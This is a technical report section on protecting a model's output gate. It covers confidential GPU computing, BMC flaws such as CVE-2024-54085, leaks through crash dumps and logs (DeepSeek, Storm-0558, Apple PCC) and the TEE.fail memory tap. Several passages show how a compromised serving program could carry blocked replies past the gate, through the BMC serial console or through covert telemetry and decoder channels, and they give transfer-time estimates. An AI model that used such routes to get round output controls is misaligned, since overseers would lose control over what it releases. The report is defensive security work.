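Few operators can use TDISP yet. The processor, GPU, firmware and drivers all have to support it, and any PCIe switch in between has to pass on the encrypted traffic. Intel says its Xeon 6 processors have the feature, which it calls TDX Connect, and that NVIDIA plans to support it on Blackwell. Linux gained initial support in version 6.19, in February 2026. But Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's 590 driver still used only staging buffers on Hopper and Blackwell. As of October 2026, *CVM-Store* describes TDISP as "not yet widely commercially available". An operator who buys servers now should ask for hardware that supports it but plan for staging buffers.

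### What the protection costs

The GPU calculates at normal speed once the data is in the protected region. The extra time comes from launching work on the GPU and from moving data across PCIe. The time for one step of a reply is roughly

t = t₀ + n·d + b/B,

where t₀ is the GPU's computing time, n the number of jobs the processor launches, d the extra delay for each launch, b the amount of data that crosses PCIe and B the speed of encrypted transfers.

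A token number has only 4 bytes, so b/B hardly matters for the reply itself. The launches matter more, and NVIDIA confirms that they are often the larger source of overhead. If the server processes 100 requests together, they share the same launches and the overhead per request is small, which helps explain the small losses in NVIDIA's own tests. A server that handles one request at a time will probably have larger losses.

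The confidential mode can also make the processor wait for each copy to finish before it does anything else. SGLang, a serving program similar to vLLM, avoids some of this delay by having a separate worker copy the tokens.

Moving the KV cache takes much longer because of its size. Sato and colleagues measured transfers of 25.8 GB per second between a processor and a small workstation GPU, and found that an extra copy through a buffer reduced the speed by 25% to 50%, even without encryption. At those speeds, the 130 MB cache of a 1,000-token reply takes about 5 milliseconds to move directly and 7 to 10 through the buffer. Encryption adds further delay, so operators will be tempted to keep the cache in unprotected memory, which Luo and colleagues found some fast confidential services do. Operators should keep the cache in protected memory, because it is equivalent to plaintext.

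Older GPUs without the confidential mode are not a safe alternative. Sato and colleagues describe how such a card can exchange data with a CVM on AMD processors at about 22 GB per second. The transfer is fast because the CVM leaves the memory it shares with the GPU unencrypted, so the host can read everything that passes through that memory.

### What the operator can no longer see

An operator who uses the mode can see much less of what the machine is doing. A snapshot of the CVM's memory contains only ciphertext. The GPU turns off its performance counters, except in a developer mode, and the hardware debugging port stops working. In August 2025, NVIDIA's profiling tools didn't work in Protected PCIe mode, and CUDA's standard function for timing GPU jobs didn't work in any confidential mode.

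These restrictions close leaks like the one in NVBleed, which used performance counters to recognise another tenant's work. But the restrictions also hide a misbehaving model or serving program from the people supposed to supervise it. An administrator who notices something strange can't look inside the CVM to investigate, and may have to shut it down and lose the evidence.

The gate is the best place to recover some of this visibility, because all output has to pass through it. It can record when and how much the model's CVM sends, and how often the classifier blocks a reply, without storing the text of the replies. The model's CVM can also send its own logs through the gate, but a compromised serving program could falsify them, so the operator shouldn't rely on them alone.

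Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the GPU also blocks every management path that could reach a tenant's data and gives the BMC only general information about the card's health. Operators should check whether that information still includes corrected memory errors, which they need to spot a Rowhammer attack. The BMC keeps its control over the rest of the server.

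## The server's management controller: the MegaRAC flaw

An output gate does not control the server's baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate computer used for remote administration. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, a widely used BMC firmware, that let an attacker take over the controller without a password. An attacker who controls the BMC can usually restart the server without its gate. A compromised program on the server can also use the BMC to send out replies that the gate has blocked.

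### What a BMC is connected to

The BMC has to work independently of the main operating system because administrators need it most when that system has crashed. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the 2026 Black Hat security conference, Moore says the BMC also has separate memory, storage and user accounts. It starts as soon as somebody plugs the server in, before the host's firmware runs, and stays on when the host shuts down.

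| Connection | What an administrator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Video | See the server's screen remotely |
| USB | Type on a virtual keyboard or start the server from a virtual disk |
| Serial console | Read the operating system's text messages and type commands |
| Firmware storage | Update the host's firmware |
| PCIe | Use the BMC's basic graphics; on some models, also read and write main memory |
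| Management buses | Read temperatures, crash records and data about the memory modules |
| Network port | Do all of this from another machine |

Some servers have a separate network socket for the BMC. On others, the BMC shares the main network card, which separates out the BMC's traffic by address before it reaches the operating system. In both cases, the BMC's traffic bypasses the host's firewall. A command can switch some BMCs from the separate socket to the shared one, so a BMC may still be online when nothing is plugged into its management socket.

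### Sending a reply out through the BMC

The host can also give commands to its BMC. In OpenBMC, open-source firmware that several large makers use, commands from the host automatically get administrator rights. Someone who has full control of the host can therefore create a BMC account without knowing any BMC password.

A compromised serving program with those rights could print a blocked reply on the serial console, where an accomplice on the management network could read it. A common speed for such consoles is 115,200 bits per second, with ten bits per character:

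4,000 × 10 / 115,200 ≈ 0.35 seconds.

The reply never crosses the host's own network connection, so a gate there can't stop it.

Jeffery, Herrenschmidt, Kerr and colleagues found an older flaw that gave the host a more direct route into the BMC (*CVE-2019-6260*, 2019). On servers with two common BMC chips, the ASPEED AST2400 and AST2500, the host could read and write all of the BMC's memory. ASPEED had deliberately built in the links that allowed this, partly so that engineers could rescue a BMC during development, and several were on by default. An attacker with administrator rights on the host could replace the BMC's passwords or install altered firmware. The flaw affected firmware from AMI, Supermicro and OpenBMC.

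Firmware can switch the links off, but some servers relied on them, so OpenBMC left the decision to the maintainers of each server model. One of the settings blocked only writing, so the host could still read the BMC's memory. According to Moore, makers kept shipping affected parts for years. Moore's companion talk at the DEF CON conference includes the newer AST2600 among the chips that ship with the links on.

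This is a particular problem for companies that rent out whole servers. A customer with full control of the host could alter the BMC and return the machine, and the next customer would run a model on it.

### CVE-2024-54085

MegaRAC is BMC firmware from AMI, which supplies many server makers. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* lists Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Nvidia among the companies whose products use AMI's BMC technology. The flaw is in MegaRAC's version of Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers.

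According to Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, an attacker who can reach that interface, over the network or from the host through an internal connection, can exploit the flaw without an account or a mistake by an administrator. Eclypsium rates the severity at 10.0 out of 10 if the interface is open to the internet. If the attacker has to be on a neighbouring network, the score is 9.6 or 9.4, depending on the version of the scoring system.

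Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on HPE's Cray XD670, testing two firmware versions on real hardware and a third in an emulator. It also confirmed the flaw on an Asus server, the RS720A-E11-RS24U, in an emulator, and on an ASRockRack device by examining the code. SecurityWeek also lists Lenovo as an affected maker. The XD670, which has eight NVIDIA GPUs, matters most here because HPE sells it for AI work.

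On the XD670, Eclypsium could create a new administrator account, which gave access to every remote function of the BMC. An attacker could use these functions to install malware, alter firmware, damage components by raising the voltage, or keep the server restarting in a loop that its operator couldn't stop. An internet search found about 1,000 exposed BMCs that might have the flaw.

This flaw appeared after AMI had fixed a similar one in 2023. AMI released patches for it on 11 March 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025), but each server maker then had to build them into its own firmware, and operators had to take servers offline to install them. NVD, the US government's database of security flaws, lists the affected versions as 12 up to but not including 12.7, and 13 up to but not including 13.5.

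In March, Eclypsium knew of no attacks that used the flaw. On 25 June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities and set a 16 July deadline for applying the remedies. Moore describes it as the first BMC flaw on that list. The listing is strong evidence that attackers had used the flaw, but it is not evidence that anyone had used it to steal a model's output.

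### How NVIDIA's researchers reached the host

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* shows how much a BMC can do to its host. The company's security team examined AMI's firmware without access to the source code, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. The team gave a talk on this work in August 2023 (DEF CON, *Breaking BMC*, 2023), so it predates CVE-2024-54085.

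One of the exploits ran the team's code on the BMC without requiring a login. This wasn't difficult, because the firmware lacked protections that have been standard on ordinary computers for years.

Once they controlled the BMC, the researchers used its remote screen and keyboard to change how the host started. This gave them access to the host's operating system without a password. Secure Boot, which lets a computer start only signed software, was off on that machine, but the researchers confirmed that the BMC could write to the host's firmware storage and turn Secure Boot off.

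The host's disk was unencrypted. On an AI server with the same weakness, an attacker could copy the model's weights and old logs, and replace the output gate with a version that lets everything through. The attacker would have to restart the server to do this, so an operator who investigates every unexplained restart would have a good chance of noticing the attack.

NVIDIA uses BMCs in its own AI servers, including the DGX H100. It reported the flaws to AMI, which fixed them and coordinated the updates with its customers.

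### The Black Hat findings

Moore, who runs the security company runZero, presented a much larger review in 2026. It covered 282 firmware versions from 40 makers, and the researchers used several language models to help examine the code. They confirmed 123 flaws, nine of them critical and 14 of high severity. Exploiting most of them requires a valid login, but four chains of flaws, in three makers' firmware, give administrator access to the BMC without one. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists OpenBMC, AMI, Supermicro, HPE and Dell among the affected suppliers, and runZero is withholding technical details until they have had time to respond.

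Moore's team also scanned the public internet and compared the results with a sample from company networks. The table includes a few remote-management devices besides BMCs.

| | Public internet | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices found | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Open to attack without a password, through flaws known before | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| The same, with the new flaws included | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |
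| Gave out a password hash before login | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |

A password hash is a scrambled form of a password, which an attacker can test guesses against on his own computer. BMCs give out these hashes because IPMI, a management protocol older than Redfish, requires it as part of the login. Turning IPMI off prevents this. A username that is hard to guess also helps, because the attacker has to name a valid account to get its hash. However, NVIDIA's team could work out valid usernames from the BMC's response times. *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a similar total from a separate count in July.

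The internet percentages are probably too low because they include 27,796 decoys, which researchers and companies set up to attract attackers. Without the decoys, the 22.9% becomes about 29%. Neither sample shows how well large AI companies protect their BMCs, and these figures count access to the BMC, which is only the first step towards the host.

Moore's chart of how far an attacker can get also covers the BlueField-3, an earlier version of the network card that could enforce a gate's network rules. An operator who relies on such a card has to protect its management connection as carefully as the server's.

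### What a BMC can read and what it has to change

A BMC can directly read whatever the host shows on its screen or prints on its serial console. A server doesn't normally show replies there, but a serving program with detailed logging might. Many BMCs can also collect crash records, which describe the processor's state and would probably contain only fragments of a reply.

Direct access to main memory is more serious, but researchers have demonstrated it only on some BMCs. HPE's iLO4, an older model, can read and write a fixed 16 MB of host memory. That's enough for about 4,000 replies of 4 KB each, if they happen to be stored there. In 2019, researchers used this access to recover encryption keys from a computer that the NotPetya malware had locked. According to Moore's companion talk, HPE's own driver, if loaded on the host, extends the access to all of memory.

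Moore's team hadn't finished this work on ASPEED's chips. The AST2500 can reach only the first 4 GB of memory, and the route they found on the AST2600 allows writing but not reading. The IOMMU can block the BMC's DMA requests, as it can any other device's. But an attacker who can change the host's firmware can turn the IOMMU off at the next restart, leaving the host as exposed as the motherboards whose firmware never turned it on.

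For everything else, the BMC has to restart the machine with different software or settings. Restarting usually destroys the replies in memory, although some data can survive a quick restart. The main danger is to files on disk and to later replies, which the server would produce without a working gate.

A CVM protects against most of this, because the processor doesn't trust the host's firmware or the devices on the board.

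| What the attacker wants | How the BMC gets it | If the model runs in a CVM |
|---|---|---|
| Console text and screen images | Directly | Still readable if software in the CVM prints a reply to the host's console |
| Crash records | Directly, on many servers | Should not include the CVM's private memory |
| Main memory | Directly on some models, with more difficulty on others | Private pages are blocked or encrypted; shared buffers stay readable |
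| Files on disk | By starting other software | Unreadable if the CVM encrypts them and the key is stored elsewhere |
| Later replies | By replacing the gate and restarting | The key service refuses to release the weights if the altered gate is part of what it checks |

The CVM doesn't stop the BMC from turning the server off. Its protection also depends on the processor getting correct information about the hardware. Moore found that HPE's iLO4 and iLO5 list ordinary users as allowed to run commands that rewrite the identity data of memory modules, though he notes that the devices may enforce stricter rules than they list. If this data gives a false size for a module, two addresses can refer to the same memory, so the processor itself has to check the data before starting a CVM.

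### A management network with no route outside

CISA's *BOD 23-02* gives US civilian agencies 14 days to take an exposed management interface off the internet or put strict access controls in front of it, and recommends an isolated management network. Following the directive would have kept most outsiders from reaching the MegaRAC flaw, CVE-2024-54085.

For an output gate, the network also has to block traffic leaving the BMC. The BMC should be able to exchange data with only one administration machine, and that machine should have no general internet access. An administrator using that machine can still read the console and copy what appears there.

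Isolation doesn't protect the BMC from its own host. *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC*, a 2018 Black Hat paper, explains that an attacker with administrator rights on the host could take over even a fully patched BMC on most servers of the time. The attacker could then use the management network to attack other BMCs. Moore therefore recommends giving each BMC its own virtual network and avoiding the shared socket.

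### Signed firmware and an independent root of trust

Makers sign BMC firmware so that the controller can reject altered versions. Signing works only if the check covers all of the firmware, and Supermicro had trouble making it do so.

| Published | Flaw | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CVE-2024-10237 | Altered firmware passed the signature check |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-7937 | Researchers got around the fix |
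| September 2025 | CVE-2025-6198 | A similar flaw on another board also defeated its root of trust |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12007 | Researchers got around the fix for CVE-2025-6198 |

NVIDIA's team found the first of these flaws. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes the next two, and Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* covers the last. An attacker must have administrator access to the BMC or trick an administrator into installing the malicious firmware. All four flaws have a similar cause: the check relied on the new firmware's own description of its signed parts. The BMC should take that description from a source that the new firmware can't change.

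A root of trust is a component that checks the firmware before the BMC runs it, as the GPU's security processor does for the GPU. It must be independent of the BMC, because a compromised BMC can report false information about itself. iLOBleed, malicious software discovered on HPE's BMCs in 2021, made updates appear to install while it stayed in place. On the Supermicro board in Ivanov's test, the root of trust checked only the bootloader, the first program to run, so an altered operating system could start after it.

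Even a complete signature check would not have stopped CVE-2024-54085, because the flaw was in AMI's genuine firmware. An attacker may also be able to reinstall an older signed version with a known flaw, as was possible on the same Supermicro board, so the BMC should block downgrades. The signature doesn't always cover settings. Moore found that on about four generations of one maker's products, an unsigned settings file could plant code that ran every time the BMC started.

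### Attestation that covers the BMC

The attestation reports from the GPU and the CVM don't cover the BMC's firmware. To close this gap, the root of trust has to measure that firmware (record a hash of each part before it runs) and sign the result. The key service can then withhold the model's weights from a server whose BMC firmware doesn't match the expected hashes.

According to iTnews' *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware*, official US guidance says that some BMCs already report integrity data to a root of trust. SecurityWeek's *CISA, NSA Share Guidance on Hardening Baseboard Management Controllers* adds that the agencies advise moving sensitive work to servers with this kind of monitoring. The guidance, which NSA (2023) announced that June, also warns that a malicious BMC could disable the host's TPM, a chip that stores integrity measurements. The key service should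 therefore treat a missing report as a failed check.

These measurements cover the firmware at start-up. Somebody who takes over the BMC later, through a flaw like CVE-2024-54085, can create an account without changing the measured code. Operators should therefore also monitor and log accounts, settings and restarts, and send the logs to a machine that the BMC can't alter.

### Removing unused functions

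Moore's first recommendation is to turn off IPMI where possible and use only Redfish. This removes the password-hash problem and, according to Moore, most of what an attacker could target. But CVE-2024-54085 was in Redfish, so that interface still needs prompt updates and a short list of addresses allowed to connect to it.

His second recommendation is to disable the command channel from the host to the BMC. This may be even more important for an output gate, because it makes the BMC harder for a compromised serving program to take over. Operators should also turn off the ASPEED memory links, remote screen access, virtual disks and the remote serial console if they don't need them. An attacker with administrator rights on the BMC may be able to turn some of these functions back on.

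An operator with staff on site can go further and unplug the management cable while the model is running, after confirming that the BMC can't use the shared socket. The BMC could still interfere with the host, but nobody could control it or collect data from it over the network. Staff would have to go to the server in person if it crashed.

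## Debug access, crash dumps and logs: DeepSeek, Microsoft and Apple

To find out why a server is slow, why it crashed or who is misusing it, engineers use tools that often copy a model's replies to places with weaker protection than the server. An output gate doesn't check these copies, and reading them may not require a hardware attack. In January 2025, anyone on the internet could read chat logs from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, because the database that held them had no password.

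### Content and clues

Some of these tools copy the reply itself. Others record only how the machine behaved while it produced the reply.

| Tool | What it records | Content or clues? |
|---|---|---|
| Request log | What customers sent and what the server returned | Content, if the operator records the text |
| Trace | The path of one request through the service's programs, with timings | Clues, unless the software attaches the text |
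| Crash dump or memory dump | A copy of a program's memory | Content |
| Debugger | Any part of a running program's memory | Content |
| Hardware debug port (JTAG) | The internal state of a chip | Potentially content |
| GPU performance counters | Numbers of operations and amounts of traffic | Clues |
| Utilisation telemetry | How busy each part of the GPU is | Clues |

Tracing tools for language models often store the text too. Grafana's *PII and secrets redaction*, a guide to one such product, describes a "generation history" and explains how to remove passwords and similar secrets before the data leaves the application. Such a filter would leave most of a forbidden reply in place, because the reply usually contains no passwords.

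A dump can contain many customers' replies at once. In vLLM, a dump of the API server's memory would include the text of the replies it was handling, and a dump of the engine core's memory would include their token IDs. A debugger gives an engineer the same access while the program is running. JTAG works below the software, so an engineer can often use it to stop a chip and read its memory even when the operating system has crashed.

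Counters and telemetry reveal much less. *NVBleed* used performance counters to work out which cartoon character another program was drawing, but couldn't read any data. *Veiled Pathways*, by Miao, Zhang and colleagues, got similar results from utilisation figures, which any program can request from NVIDIA's management library without administrator rights. Five times a second, they checked how busy the GPU's video decoder was while a browser on the same computer opened one of 40 websites with video. A classifier trained on such recordings picked the right website 89% of the time, and 98% when figures on memory use were added.

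The researchers could also tell which of four image models somebody was training, because larger models spend longer on each picture and keep the GPU's image decoder less busy. A model that only writes text uses neither decoder, so these results don't apply to its replies. Somebody inside the server could still send a reply out by switching a decoder between busy and idle in a pattern. Miao and colleagues reached at most 2 bits per second this way. At that rate, a 4 KB reply would take almost four and a half hours.

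Five readings a second were enough for the website test, so limiting how often programs can read the figures would help little. Blocking tenants' access to them altogether is better. The decoder attacks also relied on a mode that lets several programs share one GPU. As of August 2025, NVIDIA did not support that mode with confidential computing.

### DeepSeek's open database

Wiz, a cloud-security company, found the database within minutes of starting to examine DeepSeek's public web addresses. The database ran on ClickHouse, open-source software that companies often use to store logs, and accepted commands from anyone without a login.

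One table held more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January 2025. They included chat history in plain text, API keys (passwords programs use to log in to a service) and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Each entry also recorded the service that produced it and the internal function involved, as a trace does.

Visitors had full control of the database, so an attacker could probably have altered or deleted the records as well as read them. Wiz believes that, with some settings, an attacker could also have copied files from the server. The researchers didn't test this. For ethical reasons, they only listed what the database contained, so the number of exposed conversations is unknown. DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Wiz published its account on 29 January and Fortune (2025) covered it two days later, but neither account establishes whether anyone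 else had accessed the database before Wiz did.

An output gate would have made no difference here, because it controls what the API sends to a customer. The logging software wrote these chats to the database, where a visitor could read them without using the API.

The logs may have included replies that DeepSeek had withheld from its customers. They would have if the software recorded the text before the gate decided whether to block it. Operators have good reasons to keep blocked replies, which show who is trying to misuse the model and where the classifier makes mistakes. But a log of them is also especially valuable to a thief, because it collects in one place the text the gate was meant to keep in.

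Such a file is also easy to copy elsewhere. A million replies of 4 KB each take up 4 GB, which a 100 Mbps connection can transfer in under six minutes.

The first remedy is a password and a network that outsiders can't reach, which would have been enough in DeepSeek's case. A stronger one is to encrypt each entry with a public key as soon as the software writes it. The logging server needs only that key, which can't decrypt anything, and the operator keeps the private key on another machine, so someone who breaks into the database gets only ciphertext.

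### Microsoft's missing crash dump

In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and says is based in China broke into customers' email. The group had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, so it could forge tokens that the email service accepted. In September 2023, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* explained how the key had probably leaked, but Microsoft withdrew important parts of that explanation in a correction on 12 March 2024.

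| Account of September 2023 | Correction of March 2024 |
|---|---|
| A signing system crashed in April 2021, and the crash dump contained the key | Microsoft has found no dump that contains the key |
| A race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which two operations finish, let the key into the dump | The race condition affected only whether a dump could leave the secure environment |
| Staff moved the dump to a debugging system on the internet-connected company network, which was standard practice | The rules didn't prohibit this, so it could have happened; they prohibit it now |
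| Software that scans for keys missed this one | The scanning software has further limitations |
| The attackers took over an engineer's account and probably copied the dump | They probably got the key from the debugging system through such an account |

Nobody has publicly established how the attackers got the key. Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that staff mistakes let the key leave the secure environment, but the company has neither the dump nor logs of the theft, so the case is not evidence that a crash dump leaked a secret.

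The Microsoft case shows how a dump could cross a security boundary. The signing system was on an isolated network, where staff needed special accounts and workstations and couldn't use email or browse the web. These rules protected the running system, but engineers want to examine dumps where their debugging tools are, which at Microsoft was a less protected network. Software was supposed to remove sensitive data from each dump, and a scanner was supposed to catch anything left over, but by Microsoft's account neither was fully reliable.

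A model's replies would be harder for a scanner to catch than a key, because a key has a recognisable format, while a forbidden reply looks like any other text. If the dump contains the KV cache or hidden states instead of text, a text scanner will find nothing, but someone with the model's weights may be able to recover the reply.

Operators should therefore turn off dumps for the programs that handle replies, or keep the dump files inside the protected network and run the debugging tools there. Linux also lets a program exclude parts of its memory from dumps, but this is less dependable because programmers have to find every place where a library might have copied the reply.

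A CVM stops the host from taking a readable dump of its memory, but software inside the CVM can still write one. If that software saves the dump to an unencrypted disk or sends it to an outside error-reporting service, the reply leaves the CVM in the dump.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has gone furthest in removing these tools. Its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone or Mac. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 description of the design, gives examples of how ordinary cloud services can leak data. A new software version may log more than the last one without anyone outside the company noticing. A load balancer, the machine that distributes requests among servers, may record thousands of requests while engineers are looking for a fault. An administrator who rescues data from a failing server may copy users' data along with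 it.

PCC deals with each of these paths in a different way:

- *Remote access.* The servers have no remote shell, the usual means by which administrators log in and type commands. They also have no debugging tools, and nobody can switch them into a developer mode.
- *Logs.* There is no general-purpose logging system. Only records that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance can leave a server.
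- *Load balancers.* The user's device encrypts each request for particular servers, so the machines in between can't read it.
- *Disks.* A security processor creates a new encryption key for the data disk at every restart and doesn't store it. Anything a program wrote there, including a dump, becomes unreadable after the next restart.
- *Memory.* The software deletes a request's data when it has sent the response. It also recycles the memory areas that handle user data from time to time, in case something remains.

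Apple gives outsiders ways to check this. It publishes a hash of all the code for each version in a public log that it can add to but can't secretly change. A user's device sends data only to servers whose attestation matches an entry in that log. Researchers can also download the software and run it on a Mac. Apple therefore couldn't add a function that records replies without publishing evidence of it.

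They might not see that evidence immediately, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days to release the software after adding it to the log. During that time a device can confirm that a server runs a listed version, but outsiders can't yet check what the version does.

Apple built PCC to keep users' data from Apple, not to withhold replies from users, but the design would also suit an output gate. If the gate ran inside such a server, a blocked reply would exist only in that server's memory, and only until the request ended.

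The approved records can still carry small amounts of model output off the server. If a server reports one 32-bit number every second, a compromised program that can choose the number could send a 4 KB reply in about 17 minutes. If the field allows only 16 values and the server reports once a minute, the same reply would take more than five days. An operator who copies Apple's approach should therefore limit the range and frequency of each record and, where possible, have trusted software outside the model's control produce it.

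### What outsiders have found

Security researchers received the design well, with some reservations. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's pre-launch review, called it far better than many existing designs. The firm added that Apple can keep its promise to use personal data solely to answer the request only if PCC runs models that are already trained and doesn't train new ones on that data.

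*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) tested the working system from the user's side. It confirmed that iPhones and Macs use PCC, but found that they don't notify users when they send a request there and have no setting that restricts Apple's AI features to on-device models. Even simple tasks, such as summarising an email, went to the cloud. The paper also examined the single-use tokens that let a device use PCC without identifying its owner. Each contained an extra random value that isn't part of Privacy Pass, the standard the researchers expected the tokens to follow. Apple's source code contains the same addition, so it is probably deliberate.

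These findings matter for privacy because users can't decide whether to trust a server if they don't know their data is going there. But none of the findings is a leak through logs or debugging.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers outsiders up to $1 million for an attack that runs an intruder's code on a server. Eligible flaws also include accidental disclosure through faulty configuration. Apple (2026) has also published a SOC 3 report, a standard public report on a company's controls, on the system that provisions PCC for the year to April 2026. The published software is stronger evidence because the report starts from management's own assertions.

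### Similar services in 2026

In 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple will keep the ban on privileged access and publish all the software. Both rules apply to the host's operating system as well as the CVM, because Apple doesn't rely on confidential computing alone to keep out a privileged attacker. This is a sensible precaution given the attacks in the earlier sections.

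The new version is harder for outsiders to judge because, as Gu and colleagues point out, most of NVIDIA's confidential computing technology is closed. Apple planned to phase in the protections during a summer preview, so early users didn't have all of them.

Google has a comparable system called Encrypted Zone, which runs programs in isolated compartments and controls the data that passes between them. In the developer preview, a program's ordinary text output and error messages bypass those controls to allow debugging, so a program could print a reply there unchecked. Google describes this gap as temporary. In the production version, it plans either to disable this output or to require a "break glass" procedure, in which an engineer can read the messages only by triggering an event that others can see.

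This is less strict than Apple's design, because somebody can still read the data. But it lets engineers investigate a serious fault, and it should deter casual misuse if people outside the engineering team check the record.

### How attestation reveals a debug mode

NVIDIA's full confidential mode turns off JTAG and the GPU's performance counters, which developers need to find out why a program is slow. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a separate developer mode, CC-DevTools, that keeps the encryption and staging buffers but makes the counters available.

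Developer mode should therefore expose clues rather than replies. A customer still shouldn't send real data to a GPU in this mode, and can use attestation to avoid doing so. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists an entry in the attestation result for whether the GPU's debug facilities are on or off. NVIDIA notes that a GPU in developer mode fails the attestation check.

This protects only customers who run the check. In developer mode, the GPU is already marked as ready when it starts, so the driver accepts work without attestation. An operator who tunes a model in developer mode and forgets to switch back may not notice the mistake.

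A debug mode on the processor is far more dangerous. Intel's technology for CVMs, called TDX, has one in which the host can read the CVM's private memory. That would expose the model's replies, along with the keys that protect traffic to the GPU. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, propose a common format for reports on the processor, the CVM and its GPUs in Microsoft's cloud. The draft, which people from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA wrote together, includes separate entries for:

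- whether the CVM runs in TDX debug mode
- whether it may use the processor's performance counters
- whether kernel debugging was on when the operating system started
- whether the operating system had disabled debuggers at that point.

A key service should check these entries individually rather than accept the overall verdict. The draft's sample report gives a positive verdict even though it lists the processor platform's security version as out of date and code-signature enforcement as off. The sample may not describe a real machine, but it shows that a report can pass one company's policy and fail a stricter one.

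If an administrator inside the CVM attaches a debugger after the check, the report won't show that either. Leaving debugging tools out of the CVM's software, as Apple does, is safer because there is then nothing to switch on.

### What operators lose

Removing these tools makes faults harder to find. In PCC, even a new type of log record requires a new software version, because nobody can add code to a running server. If a fault appears once a week and the existing records don't explain it, engineers may need several releases to find the cause. They can reproduce many faults on a test server with invented requests and full logging, but some faults appear only under real traffic.

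The loss is more serious for detecting abuse. A gate that checks one reply at a time can miss a customer who splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions. To notice this, the operator has to compare the customer's requests over days or weeks. PCC prevents this by design, because it deletes each request and hides who sent it. That is reasonable for a service that summarises emails, but a company whose model could help someone build a weapon has a much stronger reason to keep records.

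Investigators also need evidence after a theft. In the Storm-0558 case, the suspected crash was in April 2021, and Microsoft first reported on the attack 27 months later, in July 2023. By then it had deleted the logs that might have shown how the key left.

Keeping everything for 27 months would be a poor answer for a model's replies. If a service records r replies a day and keeps each for T days, a thief who copies the log gets

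N = r × T

replies. With a million replies a day, a 30-day log holds 30 million of them, or about 120 GB. A one-day log holds 4 GB, but an investigator can then look back only one day.

The operator can avoid much of this trade-off by handling the text of replies separately from the access records. Ordinary replies need no log, or one kept for a few days. The gate can encrypt blocked replies and keep them longer, with a private key that two people must unlock together. Records of who logged in, opened a dump, changed a setting or read the blocked replies contain no model output if the operator designs them carefully, and they are small enough to keep for years.

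## Physical taps on encrypted memory: TEE.fail

A confidential virtual machine (CVM) protects a reply from the host's software, and a key service can use attestation to check that a machine runs the right output gate. On Intel servers, both protections can fail if an attacker can work out the contents of encrypted main memory. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that does this with a device attached to the memory bus, the connection between the processor and its memory modules. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, a general term for CVMs and similar technologies. The researchers obtained the key that certifies an Intel server's attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can make an ordinary computer look like a protected server that runs a gate.

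### The same data gives the same ciphertext

In a CVM, the processor encrypts data just before it leaves the chip for main memory and decrypts it on the way back. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes AMD's version, which gives each virtual machine its own key and never exposes that key to the host's software.

The processor encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes. If K is the key, a the block's address and P the data, the ciphertext C is

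C = E(K, a, P).

The encryption calculation includes the memory address, so the same data produces different ciphertext at different addresses. But nothing in the calculation changes over time, so writing the same data to the same address again produces the same ciphertext. This is called deterministic encryption. The encrypted link between processor and GPU avoids the problem by using a message counter that never repeats under the same key.

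Suppose a gate stores each verdict at the same address, as 1 for "release" and 0 for "withhold", and nothing else in that memory block changes. The block then has only two possible ciphertexts. An observer can soon tell which one means "release", because the server sends a reply shortly after writing it.

Secret keys are at risk for a similar reason. Signing software often processes its key in small pieces, each with only a few possible values. An observer who can match ciphertexts to these values can reconstruct the key.

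Text is usually harder to recover. A block holds four token numbers, and with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens there are about 2.7 × 10^20 possible combinations, far too many to match one by one. If only one token number in the block changes, there are only 128,000 possibilities. The TEE.fail demonstrations targeted keys, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a model's replies.

### What the researchers obtained

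In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues demonstrated the first such attack on DDR5, the memory type in current servers. They built their device from second-hand equipment for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of a memory tap at about $170,000. Goodin (2025) reports in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that one version fits into a 17-inch briefcase and that the attack takes three minutes. The attacker can remove the device afterwards.

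The attacker also has to control the host's operating system. The device can observe only one of at least 16 memory channels, so the researchers changed the operating system to route the data they wanted through that channel. This is a small obstacle because anyone who taps his own server also controls its software. CVMs are also meant to withstand a hostile host.

The researchers tested a fifth-generation Intel Xeon system and an AMD system with Zen 5 processors, with different results.

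Intel has two technologies of this kind: SGX protects part of a program, and TDX protects a whole virtual machine. Attestation for both depends on one Intel-signed program that holds a certification key for the machine. The researchers extracted this key from a machine that Intel's attestation rated as fully up to date, and could then sign any report they liked. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected.

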